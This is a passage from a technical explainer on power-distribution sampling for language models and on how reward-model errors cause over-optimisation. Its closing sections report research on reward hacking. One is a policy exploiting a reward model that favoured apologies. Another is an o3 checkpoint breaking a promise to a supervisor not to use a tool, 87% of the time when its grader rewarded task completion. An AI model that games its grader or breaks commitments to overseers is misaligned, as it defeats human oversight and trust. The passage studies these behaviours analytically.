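Both methods give an opening "a" a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$. For an opening "b", the weight is $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$ under the power distribution and $0.56^2 = 0.314$ under low temperature. The probability of opening with "a" is therefore 55% under the power distribution and only 38% under low temperature. Low temperature makes "ab" rarer than in the original model, even though it is the most likely response.

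The cause is again the local normalisers. After a, the squared next-token probabilities add up to 1, and after b they add up to 0.5. Low-temperature sampling divides by these sums at every step, which doubles the weight of everything that follows b. The power distribution normalises only once, over complete responses.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, a paper from May, measure the difference for any two tokens. They compare the odds of a over b under the two methods:

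$$\frac{\text{odds under the power distribution}}{\text{odds at low temperature}} = e^{(\alpha - 1)\,(H_\alpha(b) - H_\alpha(a))}$$

$H_\alpha(a)$ is the Rényi entropy of the continuations after $a$, defined as $\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_z q(z)^\alpha$, where $q(z)$ is the probability of continuation $z$. It measures how spread out the continuations are and equals $\log N$ when there are $N$ equally likely ones. In the example, it is 0 after $a$ and $\log 2$ after $b$, so the odds differ by a factor of 2. At $\alpha = 4$, with one possible continuation after $a$ and ten equally likely ones after $b$, the factor would be 1,000.

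The power distribution therefore favors tokens that lead to a few predictable continuations. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help with reasoning. In its hypothetical example, a model answers an arithmetic question by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. It is right 95% of the time after planning and 55% after guessing, or 71% overall. With low-temperature sampling at $\alpha = 4$, the model guesses 84% of the time and is right about 74% of the time. The power distribution with the same $\alpha$ sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, the most likely of which is planning and then answering correctly, and the model is right 86% of the time.

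### Rewriting a response in blocks

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with a version of Metropolis–Hastings that, like QAlign, rewrites text from a random position onwards, but builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. The model first writes a block at temperature $1/\alpha$. The sampler then accepts a rewritten text $y'$ in place of $y$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)^\alpha}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

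where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the low-temperature probability of the rewritten part. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block.

They compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programs (HumanEval), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and general requests (AlpacaEval 2, scored by win rate against GPT-4-turbo).

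| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.6% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.1% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.4% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO without training, a verifier or any data. Comparing the second and third rows tests the effect of the sequence-level target, and they differ by 4 to 6 points on the first three benchmarks. Low temperature alone accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of the improvement over ordinary sampling.

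The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Power sampling had its largest lead over GRPO, 73.2% to 13.4%, with Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, but GRPO had made that model worse at programming. On AlpacaEval 2, low-temperature sampling slightly outscored power sampling with the same model.

Karan and Du also counted how many MATH500 problems each method solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. Power sampling beat GRPO at every $k$ above one and matched the base model at large $k$, so it kept the base model's range of solutions. Ji and colleagues measured repetition more directly by sampling eight responses to each of 100 problems. The share of duplicate answers was 58.3% with low-temperature sampling, 62.5% with their own power sampler and 83.3% with GRPO.

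The sampler generates about $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $B$ is the number of tokens in each block, and $N$ is the number of rewrites per block. At the average length of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times. The rewrites also have to run one after another.

### Faster samplers

Ji and colleagues avoid the rewrites by correcting the low-temperature probabilities directly. They prove that

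$$\pi_\alpha(y_t \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)^\alpha\, \zeta(y_t), \qquad \zeta(y_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{continuation} \mid s, y_t)^{\alpha - 1}\big]$$

In the two-token example, $\zeta$ is 1 for a and 0.5 for b, which cancels the unwanted doubling. To estimate $\zeta$, the sampler takes the eight most likely candidates at each step and has the model generate eight continuations of each. In practice, it advances in blocks rather than single tokens, and it can cut the continuations short.

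The ratio of two estimates is biased even when each estimate is unbiased. Ji and colleagues therefore use the jackknife, which recomputes the result leaving out one continuation at a time, then combines these results to cancel the largest part of the bias. Without this correction, accuracy fell by 4.29% on average. Eight continuations are still a small sample, because at $\alpha = 4$ the method averages cubed probabilities, and one very predictable continuation can dominate the average. The method took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 prompt with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's sampler.

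*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with 64 partial responses and no lookahead. The model extends each response at temperature $1/\alpha$, and the sampler multiplies the response's weight by the local normaliser, $\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)^\alpha$. In the two-token example, about 38 of 100 responses open with a and 62 with b. At the second token, the normaliser is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, so responses that open with a end up with 55% of the total weight, as the target requires. Azizi and colleagues prove that $1/\alpha$ is the only temperature at which the weight update doesn't depend on which token the model drew. The weights still differ between responses, because a response loses weight where the model is uncertain about the next token.

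The sampler selects among the responses only when a few of them hold most of the weight. Turning selection off lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. Raising $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens gave a score 2.2 points higher than using 4 from the start, which lets early differences in uncertainty eliminate responses too soon.

Azizi and colleagues report these accuracies on MATH500, with times relative to ordinary sampling:

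| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Time | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 1.24× | 69.0% | 1.00× |
| Karan and Du | 70.6% | 28.3× | 74.8% | 18.2× |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.8% | 2.5–3.5× | 75.8% | 2.5–3.5× |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 1.61× | 76.1% | 1.46× |

The range for Ji and colleagues comes from their own system, so only the other times are directly comparable. Power-SMC is fast because it runs as one batch. But it computes about 64 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, compared with Karan and Du's count of 8.84 times, so a busy service would gain much less from it than a single user would.

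Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran all these methods in one set-up, using their own implementations of the two faster samplers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, low-temperature sampling scored 68.3%, Karan and Du's sampler 73.1%, Ji and colleagues' 78.2% and Power-SMC 78.9%. On GPQA, the three power samplers scored between 32.0% and 32.5%, slightly below low temperature's 33.1%. In this comparison, the sequence-level target had a clear advantage over low temperature on mathematics but not on science questions.

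Their own sampler keeps the rewriting but starts more often at positions where the entropy of the next token suddenly rises. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, whereas the choice of method comes near the beginning. Rewriting from positions with large rises produced more distinct final answers than rewriting from positions with small ones. The acceptance rule still corrects for the uneven choice of positions. The method scored 79.0% on MATH500 and 34.1% on GPQA.

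### Whether the samplers reach their target

If the samplers all drew from the power distribution, their accuracy would differ only by chance. The differences in Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's tests suggest that at least some don't. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found one reason in the original implementation, which rewrites only up to the current end of a response. Once it accepts a shorter response, it can't lengthen it again. Regenerating up to a fixed maximum length removes this bias.

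They also ran several chains with different exponents in parallel and let neighbouring chains exchange responses, so that chains with high exponents could refine the varied approaches found by chains with low exponents. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 85.6% for a single chain that generated as many tokens. With the original sampler it scored 82.2%, below the 83.9% from ordinary sampling, so the original sampler's gains on older base models don't always carry over to newer ones.

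In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether matching the power distribution is worthwhile. They fine-tuned base models to match it, and the resulting models came much closer to it than power samplers do. But the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power samplers work because they find text to which the base model assigns high probability, and that matching the distribution adds little.

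A result from Tomihari and Sato supports this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single response from Karan and Du's sampler was correct on 71.4% of MATH500 problems. Generating four responses at low temperature and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 75.6% and used fewer tokens. The better results from parallel chains are inconclusive, because a sampler that explores better also finds likelier text.

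Other attempts to train the power distribution into a model went better. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned the same model on power samples for 500 problems, which raised its accuracy with ordinary sampling from 50.8% to 64.3%. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports gains of up to 23.0 points on MATH500 from training a model on its own weighted samples. One response from the trained model scored 2.4 points higher than published power sampling with 64 candidates. But the model learned an exponent of only 1.19 to 2.02, depending on a training setting, so large gains don't require exactly matching the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$.

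### Likelihood as a reward

The power distribution is a special case of the training target from earlier sections. If the reward is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, then multiplying the reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ raises it to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. Tomihari and Sato use this to identify $\alpha = 4$ with KL-penalised training at $\beta = 1/3$. Low-temperature sampling includes the reward for the next token but omits the soft value of the tokens after it.

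That omission would cause the same kind of error with any sequence-level reward whose later part depends on earlier tokens. Likelihood is unusual because each token contributes part of the reward, so low temperature can use that part without looking ahead. If the reward is for a correct final answer, a method without lookahead has no reward to use until the end. The modest gap between low temperature and power sampling is therefore a poor guide to how much lookahead matters for other rewards.

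Likelihood also favors shorter responses, since every extra token with a probability below one lowers it. The power samples in Tomihari and Sato's experiment had an average log-probability of −0.077 per token. At that rate, another 100 tokens reduce a response's log-probability by 7.7, and at $\alpha = 4$ the extra sharpening divides its odds by about ten billion relative to ordinary sampling. Yet Karan and Du's samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Either the longer solutions were much more predictable per token, or the sampler stopped well short of its target, or both.

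Above all, likelihood is not correctness. Writing $R^*$ for the reward that people actually care about, Tomihari and Sato prove that

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[R^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(R^*,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Increasing $\alpha$ improves results on a prompt exactly when more likely responses tend to be better. In a control experiment, applying power sampling to a network with random weights raised likelihood but left accuracy at zero. In another experiment, which used made-up rewards with different correlations to likelihood, the change in reward from power sampling was roughly proportional to the covariance between reward and likelihood, and was negative when the covariance was negative.

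### When voting gets worse

Majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer among several responses, is a strong alternative to power sampling. In Ji and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting over 16 ordinary responses scored 78.9% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% for their sampler.

Combining the two might seem even better, but Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found in August that it usually wasn't. They took eight ordinary responses to each problem and weighted each vote by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha - 1}$, so that the weighted responses stood in for samples from the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$. Compared with equal votes, scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Six of these involved votes on answers to mathematics or physics problems, and the seventh a method that picks the program most similar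 to the others. The table gives their results on LiveAoPSBench, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems:

| Model | One response | Equal votes | Power weights | Repaired weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |

In the case Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the power weights raised the total probability of correct responses from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

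For example, suppose three different solutions reach the correct answer, each with probability 0.12, and one wrong solution has probability 0.16. Another 48 solutions, with probability 0.01 each, all reach different wrong answers. The correct answer leads the vote by 36% to 16%. At $\alpha = 4$, its share rises to 49% and the wrong solution's share rises to 51%, so a single response is more likely to be right than before, but a large enough vote now picks the wrong answer.

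Yang and colleagues call this coverage mismatch. Voting depends on many moderately likely solutions that agree, but the power distribution moves their probability to the few most likely texts. The chance that at least one of several attempts is correct can be high even with this mismatch, because it depends only on the total probability of correct responses.

In this example, unlike in the earlier comparison, summing before taking powers works better. Adding up the probabilities of the solutions for each answer and then raising the totals to the fourth power would give the correct answer a probability of about 96%. Sharpening complete texts is better than sharpening tokens when the text itself matters, but this example is about the answer, which many texts share.

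The second cause is dose mismatch, meaning that one exponent has very different effects on different prompts. At $\alpha = 4$, a gap of 1 between two log-probabilities multiplies the odds by 20, and a gap of 20 multiplies them by about $10^{26}$. For exponents just above 1, Yang and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\alpha \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{(\alpha - 1)^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

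so prompts whose responses vary more in likelihood move further. On such prompts, one of the eight responses can take nearly all the weight, which turns the vote into a choice of the single likeliest text.

Their fix, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces the log-probability with the response's rank among the eight. The weight rises with rank and levels off for the top quarter, so no response can dominate and every prompt gets a similar adjustment. The method doesn't require generating extra responses. SoftSat beat equal votes in five of the nine settings, tied in one, and lost by at most 1.0 point in the other three. Its largest gain was only 1.5 points, so its benefit is mainly that it avoids the damage, which it does by relying much less on likelihood.

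Neither mismatch fully explains the worst result. Nemotron's power-weighted vote was right less often than one random response, which suggests that its more probable responses were more often wrong. The experiment also reweighted a few ordinary responses instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. Yang and colleagues compared a weighted vote with repeated Power-SMC runs and got the same answer on 99.55% of questions, but they voted over the final candidates of a Power-SMC run, not over ordinary responses. Theodoropoulos and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's MATH500 score from 88.0% to 90.0% by voting across their parallel chains. Those chains used different exponents, which may have preserved some of the variety that voting needs.

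## How errors in the reward reach the policy

A learned reward $\hat R(x,y)$ equals the reward people care about, $R^*(x,y)$, plus an error. The target distribution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat R/\beta}$, so the error affects a response's probability in the same way as real quality. Overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 148 at $\beta = 0.1$.

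Errors among the highest scores matter most because the exponential gives those scores the most weight. A response can score very high because it is excellent or because the scorer overrates it. Ordinary test sets contain few such responses.

### One overrated response in 10,000

Suppose that half of the reference model's responses are good, with a true value of 1, and the other half are bad, with a true value of 0. The scorer rates all of them correctly, except that one response in 10,000 is bad and gets a score of 2. Given one good and one bad response at random, this scorer picks the good one 99.98% of the time. The table shows the target distribution that it defines:

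| $\beta$ | Overrated | Good | Average score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04% | 73.1% | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 88.0% | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 97.2% | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 0.15 | 13.6% | 86.3% | 1.13 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 18.5% | 1.81 | 7.16 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 0.001% | 2.00 | 9.21 |

As $\beta$ falls, the share of good responses rises to about 97% and then collapses, while the average score keeps rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and a developer who tracked only the score would miss the collapse.

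The error also affects earlier tokens. Suppose that after one opening every continuation is good, and after another 99% are good and 1% are overrated. At $\beta = 0.1$, soft values multiply the reference model's odds of choosing the second opening over the first by 221, while average values multiply them by only 1.1. The soft value is the right quantity for reaching the target, but it is far more sensitive to a rare error than the average is.

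*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, which raised its reward until training collapsed.

### Errors that behave like noise

Not every error causes a collapse. Suppose that across the reference model's responses, the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The target then raises the average true reward by $\sigma_R^2/\beta$ and the average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. Its divergence from the reference model is $(\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2)/2\beta^2$, so the true gain is

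$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\, \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true reward never falls, however small $\beta$ becomes. At least for normally distributed rewards, the formula also gives a simple reason for the square-root relationship, which Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation did not explain.

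### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of the decline. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fitted

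$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the decline has cancelled half of the gain that the linear term alone would give. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls more gradually. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.

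Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't produce these peaks. The reward models must also have had more damaging errors, such as overrating unusual responses.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the gold score, which it affected much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the theory, since the penalty contains no information about which responses the scorer overrates.

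More comparisons improved the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The proof treats the true rewards of different responses as independent normal draws. A KL budget of $K$ limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The number of comparisons separately limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. The best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average.

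The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by about 2.3 units of KL, and increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the predicted gain by only about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller learned ones, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ and for exponential reweighting. The independence assumption is strong, since a reward model is useful because it generalises to responses nobody compared. The good fit suggests the formula captures how slowly extra data helps, but it doesn't show that real reward models learn nothing beyond their training pairs.

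### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. For each method, they tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

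Win rates rose and then fell as divergence from the reference model increased. With a light penalty, the largest models often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, and the smallest started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this problem. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

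The cause may differ from the one in reinforcement learning. Many policies minimise the DPO loss, including some that favour responses nobody compared, as the earlier comparison of "ba" with "bb" showed. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree, all three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data.

When a policy is trained against an explicit reward model, a bad response gains probability because the reward model overrates it, but DPO can make a bad response more likely even if it was never scored. In the *Ultra-DPO* experiments described earlier, the DPO policy's win rate peaked and fell at divergences where the policy trained against an explicit reward model was still improving. This shows that the decline can start at a lower divergence under DPO, but it does not show that reinforcement learning avoids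 the decline.

### When a small divergence guarantees nothing

A small KL divergence might seem to guarantee that the policy can't exploit errors much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this depends on how often the reference model produces extreme rewards. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$,

$$e^{tz}\, \Pr(\hat R > z) \to \infty \quad \text{as } z \to \infty$$

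A reward distribution has a heavy tail if extreme rewards become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's reward has a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy within the limit has an average reward above that level.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds $z$ with probability $z^{-3}$ under the reference model. A policy could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behave like the reference model. This would raise the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the probability were $e^{-z}$, the same change would require a divergence of about 10.

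If the extreme rewards come from errors and true quality has a light tail, the score can rise enormously while true quality stays essentially unchanged. In this case, the partition function is infinite at every $\beta$, so the target distribution doesn't exist. The theorem requires only deterministic transitions and a reward that depends on the finished text, so the errors don't have to be independent of quality.

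With light tails, a KL limit does bound the average reward, and a small limit permits only a small change in it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. This result requires independence. In the example with one overrated response in 10,000, all rewards are bounded, but every overrated response is bad, so lowering $\beta$ still destroys quality.

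Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat, the rewards from one of them, Starling-7B-alpha, looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

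These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for those models, but they don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation. Samples of that size also provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million responses. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. They can still follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range that matters in practice, though capping the reward removes the danger.

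### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so making a rare response vastly more common adds relatively little to the charge. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

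This stronger penalty turns a scorer's ordinary accuracy into a guarantee. If the mean squared error of the reward is $m$ on the reference model's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\hat R - R^*|\big] \le \sqrt{m\,\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)}$$

A developer can estimate $m$ from reference responses with trusted scores, and the bound then applies to a policy that the scorer was never tested on. No similar bound follows from $m$ and the KL divergence alone.

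With a penalty of $\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat R(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example with the overrated response, this policy at $\beta = 0.5$ is good 99.96% of the time and produces the overrated response 0.04% of the time. No value of $\beta$ does better than about 97% with the KL penalty. But the penalty doesn't distinguish errors from merit. If the response with a score of 2 were truly twice as good as the rest, the chi-squared penalty would hold it back just as firmly.

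In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues use this penalty to choose among sampled responses. Their method estimates $\lambda$ from the candidates, then applies the linear weights by rejection sampling. They prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as the number of candidates grows, whereas with best-of-$n$ it can. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also tries to protect best-of-$n$ through pessimism, which means lowering scores that are likely to be unreliable.

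### Checking a scorer before using it

A separate scorer lets a developer look for overrated responses before any policy is trained on its scores. Random test pairs are a poor way to find them. In the example, a set of 2,000 pairs has only a one in three chance of containing any. But if the developer scores 100,000 responses from the reference model, about ten will be overrated and will rank at the top, so reading the ten highest-scoring responses would expose the fault.

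*Whether or Where?* (2026) develops a more formal version of this idea, using a reward model's calibration among its highest scores to signal when best-of-$n$ will go wrong. It presents the test as a pre-deployment audit that requires independent verification of true quality. The audit covers only the responses the developer samples. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may later produce text the reference model would almost never generate, and the reward model's accuracy on such text remains unknown.

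The developer can also correct a scorer by collecting new judgments on the responses it overrates and retraining it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

Averaging the scores of several scorers can reduce the effect of one scorer's error. If a second scorer gives the overrated response 0, its average score is 1, the same as for a good response. At $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated response's share of the target then falls from 81.5% to 0.02%. This works only if the scorers make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members can share errors.

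Developers have no comparable check on a policy trained with DPO. They can compute its implicit reward, but that reward is high by definition for any response the policy produces much more often than the reference model does, so it can't show that the policy produces the response too often. The implicit reward's accuracy on test pairs isn't a reliable guide either. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, that accuracy had no discernible relationship with summary quality among models of the same size. People or a separate scorer can still judge the policy's output, but only after the policy has learned the mistake, and correcting it means training the policy again.

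### Stopping short of a flawed target

Better sampling can make results worse if the target is wrong. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, an exact sampler returns the overrated response 81.5% of the time. Importance resampling with 16 candidates can return that response only if it is among the 16, which happens 0.16% of the time. Otherwise, resampling almost always returns a good response. Best-of-16 is equally safe here, but best-of-10,000 returns the overrated response 63% of the time.

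Limited search therefore gives some protection against reward errors, but it is unreliable. It misses rare excellent responses as easily as rare bad ones, and the strength of the protection depends on computing power rather than any judgment about the scorer. More computing power can remove the protection even if the reward stays the same.

Reinforcement learning offers less of this protection because the effects of rare reward errors accumulate over training. A run of 100,000 samples from something close to the reference model would include about ten overrated responses. Once most other responses score 1, each overrated response has an advantage of about 1, while the rest have almost none. The updates then make overrated responses more common in later samples.

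### Policies that track the grader

Training can also go wrong when the reward is correct on every training response. A policy might earn high scores by doing the task as intended, or by predicting what the grader, the process that assigns the reward, will accept. If both approaches produce the same responses, the reward cannot distinguish them. The approaches produce different responses only when the grader's criteria differ from what the developer wants.

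In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented documents stating that its grader favoured one behaviour while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favoured the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured how far the two copies differed. They included both preferences because a model that reads only about the grader's might infer that users share it, as they explain in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

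They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did. The model's choices in conflicts between other authorities changed much less.

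This is good evidence that the run made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned about its grader. It doesn't show that scoring complete responses was the cause, because the study didn't compare such scores with rewards for individual steps, and a policy could also track a grader that scores steps. Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied a single run, mostly with short programming tasks. In December, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The method needs careful tuning for each model, so the negative result could be due to either Olmo's training or the test setup.

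In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), also from December, van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They hope that identifying the pressures behind misaligned traits will let developers address the root cause. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest one such pressure, hypothesizing that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Attention to the grader can raise scores on every task, while a habit that helps only with Python puzzles can raise scores only on those puzzles. If this hypothesis is right, dividing the same scores more finely among tokens would not by itself remove the pressure.
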